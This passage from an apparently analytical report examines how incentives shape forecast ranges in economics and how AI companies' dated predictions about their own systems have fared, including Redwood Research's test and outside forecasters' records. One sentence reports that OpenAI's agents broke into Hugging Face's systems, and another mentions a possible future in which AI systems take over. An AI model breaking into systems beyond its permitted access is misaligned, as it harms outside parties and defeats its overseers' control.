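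These theories are about where forecasters place their best guesses, and they don't predict how wide a range anyone should publish. They matter for ranges indirectly, because a reader may treat the spread of many forecasters' best guesses as the range of likely outcomes. That spread is too narrow when reputation dominates, because the guesses bunch together, but it may be about right by accident when publicity dominates.

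Central banks don't enter forecasting contests, so their incentive to stay close to other forecasts should be stronger than their incentive to stand out. The Federal Reserve's forecasters make nearly the same errors as other forecasters, but the data they share is enough to explain the similarity.

### Advice to governments

Some economists think that governments demand false certainty from forecasters. Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how proposed US laws would affect the federal deficit. In March 2010, the CBO estimated that President Obama's health care law would reduce the deficit by $138 billion over ten years. In March 2017, it estimated that a bill to repeal part of that law would reduce the deficit by $337 billion. Neither estimate came with a range. In 2017 the CBO explained in words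 why its estimate was uncertain and said that it had aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes, which implies that its staff had some distribution in mind.

It is hard to say how wide that distribution might be. Manski cites the economist Alan Auerbach, who wrote that, for similar estimates of tax changes, one could often honestly report a figure half or twice the published one.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the CBO, told Manski in 2010 that he expected Congress would be very unhappy if the office included uncertainty in its official estimates. In 1963 the economist Oskar Morgenstern described a similar pressure on statistical agencies, which feared losing funding if they admitted doubts about their numbers. Consultants report that clients want a single figure.

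This is testimony from people in a position to know, but nobody has compared the budgets of candid agencies with those of agencies that hide their doubts. Manski examined the claim that the public can't cope with uncertainty and found little evidence for it. He points to climate science as a field that tries hard to quantify its uncertainty for governments, and he recommends that the CBO publish the 10th and 90th percentiles of the outcomes it considers possible. Anyone could then score them as an 80% range.

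His examples concern agencies that publish no range. They fit the energy agency, which publishes a range without a probability, better than they fit the Bank of England or the Federal Reserve.

Some institutions also have reason to avoid publishing numbers that forecast their own failure. A central bank that projects above-target inflation three years from now may be asked why it isn't raising interest rates. A finance ministry that projects a large deficit has to defend its budget. Both can avoid this by assuming that their plans succeed. That assumption shifts the center of the forecast range without changing its width, and a central bank can reasonably defend it by saying that it intends to hit its target.

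### Professional forecasters

The best evidence on whether experts' ranges are too narrow comes from surveys in which forecasters put their own probabilities on outcomes. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks forecasters how likely growth or inflation is to fall into each of several ranges. In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a Liberty Street Economics post, Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed compared the answers from 1982 to 2022 with the outcomes. He divided each forecaster's squared error by the variance that the forecaster's own answers implied. The ratio should average one if forecasters judge their own accuracy correctly.

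For forecasts between one and two years ahead, the average ratio was between two and four. At face value, a 90% range would contain about 76% of outcomes at a ratio of two and about 59% at a ratio of four. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, so forecasters were slightly more accurate than they thought.

The margins of error are large, and for inflation they include a ratio of one at every horizon. For growth, the overconfidence is statistically clear only beyond six quarters. A few very certain forecasters can also dominate an average of ratios, and certainty varied widely in this group. Some forecasters gave growth a standard deviation below one point in nearly every survey, while others often gave one above two points. The typical forecaster may therefore be less overconfident than the average suggests.

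The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study that reached a harsher conclusion from 16,559 forecasts made in the same survey since 1968. Forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they claimed to be 100% certain, they were right about two times in three. The two studies probably measure different things. A forecaster who puts most of her probability on growth of 2% to 3% is wrong if growth is 3.1%, but her squared error is small.

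The European Central Bank runs a similar survey of about 60 forecasters. According to *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), each forecaster spreads probability over nearly six ranges on average, relying mostly on judgment. This is more cautious than claiming certainty, but only a comparison with the forecasters' errors can show whether it is cautious enough.

An institution's ranges don't simply reflect the judgment of the people in it. The Federal Reserve, for example, doesn't let its officials set the width of its bands. When officials do judge uncertainty, they lean toward caution. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* reports that in well over half of the projections published from late 2007 until the paper was written, most officials called the outlook more uncertain than usual. They may have been too cautious, or they may have been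 right, since those years followed an unusually calm period. They also risk nothing by giving this answer, because it doesn't change the band and nobody scores it.

### Budgets, climate and intelligence

Official budget forecasts are the clearest case of a forecast's center being biased toward the outcome its publisher wants. In a 2011 study, Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments expected faster growth and healthier budgets than they got. The bias was larger in forecasts made three years ahead than in those made one year ahead, and larger during booms. It was also larger in euro-area countries, whose rules cap the deficit, presumably because an optimistic forecast is the easiest way to comply with a cap. Chile, where panels of outside experts set key assumptions behind the budget, didn't show the bias.

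The case for independent forecasters is weaker elsewhere, because forecasters without a political motive for optimism have also been too optimistic. In the United States, the nonpartisan CBO was about as accurate as the president's own economists and private forecasters, and it shared their optimism. Reifschneider and Tulip found that growth from 1996 to 2015 was about 0.9 points lower than these forecasters had predicted around three years ahead, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Private forecasters had no budget to defend, so a wish to flatter the government can't explain their error. In Britain, the independent Office for Budget Responsibility took over official forecasting in 2010, and for years it also predicted a recovery in productivity growth that didn't come.

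Climate scientists seem to err the other way, toward caution. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that they tend to "err on the side of least drama". Several changes, such as sea-level rise, were turning out larger than official assessments had projected. The researchers attribute this to scientific norms of restraint and skepticism, which make an alarming claim riskier to a scientist's standing than a cautious one. This argument, too, is about where a range is centered. It rests on selected quantities, and the researchers acknowledge that some projections had been too high.

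Canadian intelligence forecasts provide evidence that an institution's caution affects its confidence. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what wouldn't, but they were underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Their underconfidence was greater in forecasts that mattered more to policy.

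That last detail is what one would expect if analysts feared blame. When an event doesn't happen, an analyst can defend having given it a 75% chance but not a 95% chance. The Canadian analysts were giving probabilities of events, and the equivalent for a range is to make it wider than the evidence requires. They wrote for a few officials who could question them afterwards. Economists who compete for newspaper coverage have no such readers, and their forecasts err in the opposite direction.

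### Do wide ranges cost trust?

Agencies that leave out ranges often say that showing uncertainty undermines public trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531. In a typical experiment, participants read that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

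The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, which is small, and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in its source by 0.21. On the BBC site, readers' trust was about the same whether they saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% alone or with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%.

One experiment showed people the original range, one half as wide, or one twice as wide. Doubling the width did not significantly reduce trust. Halving it, or using milder words, raised trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation over the original. The reward for narrow ranges that Yaniv and Foster describe appears here too, but it is modest.

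Those numbers described the present, and people might react differently to a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested this in a May 2020 experiment with 2,309 British adults (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). About half read a current figure for daily COVID-19 deaths, and the other half read a forecast that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week. Some of the forecast readers also saw a range of 371 to 1,081, a span larger than the estimate itself. The range made no significant difference to their trust in the number or in the people behind it. In a companion study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range around a hospitalization rate slightly lowered trust in the number and left trust in its source unchanged.

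Kerr and colleagues, however, cite a study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists generally. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes surveys in which 25% to 49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Even when the average effect is near zero, a minority may react badly.

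All of these experiments end before the outcome is known, so they measure the drawbacks of a range but not its main benefit, which comes when the central number turns out wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* comes closer to testing that benefit. It reports a randomized trial using announcements about COVID-19 vaccines, and concludes that unwarranted certainty can help at first and do damage later, when people meet conflicting information. The uncertain announcement in that trial combined a range with an explanation, so it isn't clear which of the two helped.

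The participants in these experiments were members of the public, but Holtz-Eakin was worried about members of Congress, who decide an agency's funding. The experiments are good evidence that a central bank or a health agency can publish a range in a press release without harm, but weak evidence about what happens when an official presents one to a budget committee.

### Pressures on the center and on the width

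A range with the right width will still hold too few outcomes if its center is biased. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of one point, and a publisher centers its 90% range, ±1.645 points, one point too low. The range then holds about 74% of outcomes. A checker who looked only at coverage would conclude that the range was too narrow and recommend widening it instead of correcting the center. The checker could identify the bias from the percentiles at which outcomes fall, because the misses would be mostly at one end.

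Most of the well-documented incentives affect where a range is centered rather than how wide it is. Contests encourage forecasters to move away from the consensus, while concern for reputation may keep them closer to it. Governments lean toward good news, and climate scientists toward undramatic news. Central banks tend to forecast close to their own targets, for reasons that are partly legitimate. The Bank of England's early fan charts also leaned in a direction that the data didn't support. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, the first outside evaluation of the charts, found that the committee worried too much about high inflation, which is a natural fear for a committee whose job was to prevent it.

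Basing the width on past errors offsets much of this. In the example, if the publisher's forecasts have always been one point too low on average, her past errors already include the bias, and their typical size is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. A 90% range that extends 1.645 times that far on either side of the same biased center holds about 91% of outcomes. The bias makes the range less sharp, because it is 41% wider than a better-centered one would be. This protection disappears when the bias is new, as it was for inflation in 2021.

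Incentives can affect a range's width most when people choose it by judgment. Readers prefer informative answers, which pushes forecasters toward narrower ranges, while fear of blame pushes them toward wider ones. *Fostering trustworthy information* treats exaggerating uncertainty for strategic reasons as just as irresponsible as hiding it. Which pressure is stronger seems to depend on who will complain, as it did for the survey forecasters and the intelligence analysts.

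The most common response to pressure, though, may be to avoid publishing a range that anyone can score. The CBO gives a single number, the energy agencies give cases without probabilities, and the Bank of England has replaced its fan charts with scenarios. A study of published ranges leaves these forecasts out, so it will tend to understate how much incentives matter.

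## AI companies' dated predictions about their own systems

AI companies have given dates for what their own systems will be able to do, and some of those dates have now arrived. These statements appear in letters to governments, livestreams and executives' essays. Some are forecasts of what will probably happen. Others are goals, which a company can miss without having misjudged anything, since it never gave the odds. An executive who names a year in an interview may be giving only a personal view.

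### Anthropic and "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In a web post summarizing them, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It defined such systems as able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to someone working on a computer, work on their own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

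This forecast has a window and a partial definition but no probability. Its strength also varies between documents. In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which would be fair wording even if the chance were one in five. Anthropic also wrote there, without qualification, that the technology "will be built during this Administration", meaning by January 2029. The web post credits its sentence to a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But Amodei wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer, according to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

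Amodei has kept restating the forecast. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or possibly considerably further out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a passage from the same essay in which he thought AI might be "more capable than everyone in only 1–2 years". In a February interview, he gave a window of one to three years, with near-certainty by 2035 (Patel, 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the finding that models improve predictably as companies train them with more computing power.

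| Published | Wording | Window implied |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "Expect" | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| January 2026 | "As little as" 1–2 years | From early 2027 or 2028, perhaps much later |
| February 2026 | Within 1–3 years | Early 2027 to early 2029 |
| June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold 1–2 more years | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

The early edge of Amodei's window moved about seven months later in the fifteen months between the first row and the last. It would have moved fifteen months if he had always answered "one to two years", so he has done better than that, but all the movement has been toward later dates. The June version is also a conditional projection, like a central bank's, and nobody has defined how to tell whether the scaling laws have stopped holding. His latest remark, from September, is even harder to check. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob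 Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said he expected AI capabilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year.

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve, but he didn't say whose code he meant. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. A footnote adds that Anthropic's leaders have estimated the share at 90% or more if throwaway scripts count. His prediction was therefore at least several months too early for Anthropic's merged code, roughly right if throwaway scripts are included, and almost certainly wrong if he meant all the code in the world.

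Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, made the forecast that would be easiest to score. In *Import AI 455*, his personal newsletter, Clark (2026) put the chance that a leading model will train its own successor without human help at about 60% by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027 and didn't expect it in 2026, which leaves 30% for 2028 and 40% for later or never. If it doesn't happen by the end of 2027, his numbers imply a 43% chance for 2028 (0.3/0.7). Clark also wrote that a miss would reveal "some fundamental deficiency" in current methods, so he couldn't dismiss one as bad luck, as a 60% forecast would otherwise allow.

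A month later Clark and a colleague wrote *When AI builds itself* for the company, and its timeline marks the same event with "20XX?". They describe three possible futures but don't give any of them a probability. Progress could stall, which they think unlikely; AI could do most of the work while humans choose the direction, which is where they think the evidence points; or AI systems could take over completely. The only dated projection left is that, if the trend holds, AI could handle tasks in 2026 that take a person days, and tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

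### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced on a livestream that it aimed to have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called the dates internal goals that OpenAI plans around and said they might be quite wrong. The Information, a technology news site, nevertheless reported a "very specific prediction". OpenAI gave neither date a probability or a range. On the criteria for an automated researcher, TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, as saying that the company would aim for one and "define what that means".

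OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reported that the company had met its first deadline by reaching the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

That definition is reasonable, and OpenAI published more supporting data than most companies do. By mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work, and the agents' success rates on tasks of several lengths had generally risen since January. But OpenAI didn't define an intern until the day it declared success, ten months after setting the goal, and it didn't state what success rate would have counted as failure. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the analysis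 left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but if OpenAI had written the definition a year earlier, readers could have judged the claim without relying on the company.

OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date for its automated research goal but changed the goal itself. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the company was tracking toward a fully automated researcher by that date. By June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote only that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside its own staff. In September, OpenAI again aimed for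 an automated researcher by March 2028, but one that works "under human supervision". A system that did a third of OpenAI's research in March 2028 would meet the June wording but not the October 2025 goal.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large companies have published less, and most of it comes from their leaders' interviews. Clark quotes Google DeepMind's published position on automating alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) as saying that this "should be done when feasible". On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human mental abilities) at 50% by about 2030. He also suggested a test in which a few hundred leading experts would spend a month or two looking for an obvious flaw in the system. His forecast was a spoken remark,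 but it had a date, a probability and something close to resolution criteria. Neither Anthropic's official forecast nor OpenAI's goals had all three when they came out.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that AI would probably write most of the code for Meta's AI projects within 12 to 18 months, a period that ended in October 2026. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was "now in sight", without giving a date.

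Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. In August 2025 he promised that xAI would release its Grok 5 model by the end of that year, and in October he gave it a 10% chance of being AGI. xAI had still not released Grok 5 in November 2026, when he predicted that it would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (November 2026).

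| Statement | Kind | Probability | Written test | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: powerful AI by early 2027 | Forecast | None | Four properties, no judge | Open |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Remark | None | None | Late at Anthropic by the stricter count |
| Clark: AI trains its successor by end of 2028 | Personal forecast | 60% | One sentence | Open |
| OpenAI: research intern by September 2026 | Goal | None | Written afterward | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
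| OpenAI: automated researcher by March 2028 | Goal | None | None | Open, wording has shifted |
| Hassabis: AGI by about 2030 | Remark | 50% | Experts look for flaws | Open |
| Zuckerberg: AI writes most of the code for Meta's AI projects by October 2026 | Remark | None | None | Window closed |
| Musk: Grok 5 by end of 2025 | Remark | None | Release of the model | Missed |

### Redwood Research's test

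Anthropic's four properties don't specify what powerful AI could do in practice. Redwood Research inferred three abilities from Amodei's fuller description, in which millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed. In its reading, such systems could do AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do it now. They could also do nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood counts the forecast as wrong if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

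Redwood also had to guess the probability Anthropic meant. "We expect" suggests more than 50% and "could emerge" perhaps 25%, so Redwood assumed about 50%. Redwood acknowledges that a single outcome can't discredit a 50% forecast. It asks only that Anthropic admit the miss if there is one and adjust.

July 2027 is late for anyone who needs to prepare, so Redwood worked backward to milestones for 2026. It started from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by outside forecasters in which comparable systems appear in September 2027. In October 2025, real progress was about four months behind the scenario. To have powerful AI by March 2027, companies would have to fit the scenario's remaining 27 months into 17, so Redwood shortened every step to roughly 60% of its original length. The last column of the table compares the milestones with what companies have since published. The task lengths come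 from METR, an independent evaluator that measures the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Redwood halves METR's figure to allow for messier work inside companies.

| Date | Milestone on the way to powerful AI in March 2027 | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes day-long tasks | METR: 12 hours, so 6 after halving |
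| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, two-week tasks | METR: at least 16 hours in spring, so 8 or more |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast, tasks of many months | OpenAI: some tasks of a few days, under human direction |
| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | Google, October: people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes |
| February 2027 | AI does all AI research | |

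AI advanced much faster in 2026 than Redwood had expected. Redwood had forecast that by the end of the year AI would manage nearly day-long tasks and engineers would work about 1.75 times as fast. AI reached roughly that task length by spring. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing four times as much as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR has found that developers overestimate such gains, but even half the reported figure would exceed Redwood's forecast.

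Progress on long tasks has still fallen behind the pace that Anthropic's forecast seems to require. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, METR's measure would grow from 12 hours in March 2026 to 160 hours around June 2027. That length corresponds to Redwood's two-week milestone, which would then be reached a year behind schedule. Anthropic's own projection of week-long tasks in 2027 is therefore slower than its 2025 forecast would need, if Redwood has reconstructed that forecast correctly.

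Redwood gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. It mainly relied on METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which in late 2025 pointed to tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026. Critics argue that AI will speed up AI research long before it can do all of that research, which would make the trend steeper. Redwood replies that even making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because other things, such as computing power, also limit it. Critics also argue that a breakthrough could come, but Redwood thinks breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happen about once a decade.

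Redwood takes more seriously the argument that AI could barely do any independent software work 18 months earlier, so a trend fitted to that period is flimsy, and that companies could start training specifically for long tasks. It accepted that this should make forecasters less certain. The spring results support some of that caution, since the models reached the year-end figure about eight months early. But Redwood also expects delays that the trend leaves out. Beating good engineers is easier than beating the best ones, the last few missing skills may take a long time, and powerful AI might arrive one to four years after fully automated engineering.

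One weakness of the method is that its milestones assume smooth progress. If capabilities jumped suddenly, AI could miss every milestone and still reach the predicted level on time. Anthropic also has not endorsed Redwood's definition.

Anthropic's leaders seem to have moved toward Redwood's view, judging by Clark's numbers. He gave a 30% chance that AI would train its own successor in 2027, which is close to the first of Redwood's three conditions. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, about 15% falls before July. Amodei's June essay seems more confident, though the period it covers doesn't start until mid-2027.

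Anthropic's forecast window is open as of December 2026. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so they meet the Nobel standard in at least one discipline. But in June Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's ability to choose which problems to work on. In October the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could "not yet" do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

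### Predicting a model from smaller ones

Companies have a better record when they predict something narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company's researchers forecast GPT-4's loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They measured it on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. Loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. The researchers fitted a power law to smaller models, trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the extended curve accurately predicted GPT-4's loss.

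Loss means little to users, so before training finished the team also registered a forecast of how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a standard test. They sorted most of the problems into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest. The method did not work for some other abilities. On one reasoning task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

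Predicting a model's score from its size resembles hurricane forecasting more than inflation forecasting, because the relationship is stable and each new model gives a quick, clear result. But unlike the dated forecasts, it doesn't predict when the company will build the model or what the model will be able to do at that score. The GPT-4 Technical Report also gave no error range around the curve, so GPT-4's match to it shows that the method was accurate once, but not how far off it usually is.

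Google DeepMind's latest figures describe a trend but include no forecast. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that the lab's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate and that AI had not significantly sped up the lab's progress. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. Epoch AI's own index also showed Gemini closer to the leading models than at any time since February, so the jump seems real.

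Google could easily turn this into a forecast by extending the line to its next model and adding a band based on how far earlier models were from the line. Without that band, outsiders can't tell whether Argon was a normal deviation or a sign that the trend had changed.

### Danger thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list capabilities they consider dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections they must have in place once a model has those capabilities. An early forecast of when a model will reach such a threshold would be most useful here, because the protections take months to build. The versions of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks in force in late 2025 gave no date for reaching the next threshold, though the EU's code of practice for AI companies calls for such estimates.

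Anthropic's framework relied on frequent testing. It required new tests once a model had used four times as much effective computing power as the last one tested, or after six months of further improvements. This implies that Anthropic believed no model would go from safely below a threshold to well beyond it between tests.

The reports that come with new models have sometimes made short-range forecasts. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* gave a "substantial probability" that the next model would need stricter protections, called ASL-3. Anthropic released its next top model, Claude Opus 4, with those protections in May because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, also from February 2025, predicted that the company's models would soon cross its "high" threshold for biology, and in July OpenAI began treating a new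 product as having crossed it. Both forecasts were right, as far as their vague wording allows, but they looked only one model ahead, and each company decided for itself whether its model had reached the threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly assesses the finished model against a list of critical capability levels.

A late warning disrupted OpenAI's work in August 2026. On August 7, the company found early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. It moved the work to more secure systems, and in the training work it analyzed, the computing power used on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week.

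### The pressures on the dates

Investors have the most obvious reason to like an early date. OpenAI announced its two goals on the day it finished converting into a public benefit corporation, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* linked them to its spending plans. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI came as the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, prepared to sell shares to the public. In October Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a US company submits before its first public share sale. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core business plan in the filing is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and Anthropic says it will lose to rivals if it fails. A company selling shares on that plan gains if investors expect it to succeed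 soon.

But the timing proves little, because these companies raise money so often that almost any statement would fall near a financing round. Amodei also doesn't seem to be saying what investors ask him to say. When a director suggested this year that Anthropic run a campaign about AI's benefits, he refused on the spot, according to a report by The Information, translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). Some of the company's investors complained that he ignored even experienced technology leaders. Still, a system that could endanger humanity within two years would also be extremely valuable, so a frightening forecast can also attract investors.

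US law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that come with proper warnings, but the protection doesn't cover a first share sale, so a company takes a legal risk if it puts a dated prediction in its S-1, the filing for that sale. Anthropic's S-1 does warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), though Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger considerably compared with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

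A company that wants something from lawmakers has a reason to name an early date. Anthropic's 2025 recommendations asked for tighter limits on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and both requests sound more urgent if powerful AI is 18 months away. An early date also invites regulation, so a company that fears regulation might be more cautious about naming one. Amodei wants binding rules, so for him both effects favor an early date. An early date may also help with recruiting, because researchers may prefer to join a company where the decisive work seems close. Rivals might respond by speeding up, or by becoming more willing to agree on a slowdown. All of these effects on the published dates are conjecture, since nobody has measured them.

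The wording of these predictions changes with the setting. Anthropic made a stronger claim in a web post than in the formal submission the post summarized, though careless editing would also explain the difference. Clark gave a probability in his own newsletter but left it out of the company's article a month later. Redwood's author knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, though many staff expected it only somewhat later. If that is right, the official date was earlier than a typical employee would have given. This fits the economists' finding that forecasters who gain most from publicity make the forecasts furthest from the consensus. It would also fit the simpler explanation that companies publish their leaders' opinions and that people who found AI companies are unusually optimistic about AI.

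Sincere belief probably explains much of why AI companies make these predictions. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, which it would be unlikely to do just to support a marketing claim. The commitment is weaker evidence about the predicted date, since strong demand for ordinary AI products could justify much of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also change the outcome by changing their own plans. Both say they might slow down, OpenAI if it finds that it can't make a system safe enough, and Anthropic if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Their dates assume that neither does. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks this summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. When it later restricted Astra, it shifted computing power to other models and made up about 85% of the drop. That suggests a partial restriction may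 delay a date by less than the lost work implies. But a company that misses its date can also cite a restriction as the reason, which outsiders can't easily check.

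## Outside groups' forecasts of AI progress and how they have fared

Forecasters outside the AI companies have put probabilities on their predictions more often than the companies have, and several have graded the results. Most of their records cover only a year or two, and one strong new model can settle several questions at once.

### A survey of 421 forecasters

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI reviewed the results and found that most respondents were fairly junior and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

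The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The first five rows are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Annualized revenue is December's revenue times 12.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
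| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard math | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 40. OpenAI announced its much stronger o3 model soon after some people had answered, which makes that baseline a little unfair, but a no-change forecast starting from o3's scores would still have missed by 30 points.

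Outcomes were above the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, though the forecasts for two of those were nearly exact. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents hadn't extrapolated the trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

Revenue was almost twice the forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even starting from $6.4 billion.

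Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three decisions by one company are little evidence, but Epoch AI cites a study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting contests) also badly underestimated how much AI would help people with biology.

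Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest but were about as accurate. All of these comparisons use medians, so they test where the forecasts were centered, not whether anyone's range had the right width. After Epoch AI published its review, the OSWorld result rose from 66.3% to 72.6%, which increased the miss from 6 points to 13.

### Benchmarks that fill up

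A benchmark score can't pass 100%, and the practical ceiling may be lower. Epoch AI has run many models on SWE-Bench Verified, and together they have solved 87% of the problems. Other analyses suggest that 5% to 10% of the questions are faulty. A forecast range up to 95% could therefore have included impossible scores. The theoretical maximum on RE-Bench is about 1.8, and some respondents forecast higher scores.

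Scores on a test tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time, so the size of a forecast's error depends on when someone checks it. If p is the score, ln(p/(1 − p)) rises at a constant rate along such a curve. For example, if the best score rises from 5% to 95% in a year, ln(p/(1 − p)) rises from −2.9 to 2.9, or about 0.49 a month. At that rate, a forecaster whose timing is off by a month misses by 12 points when models score 50%, and by about one point when they score 97%.

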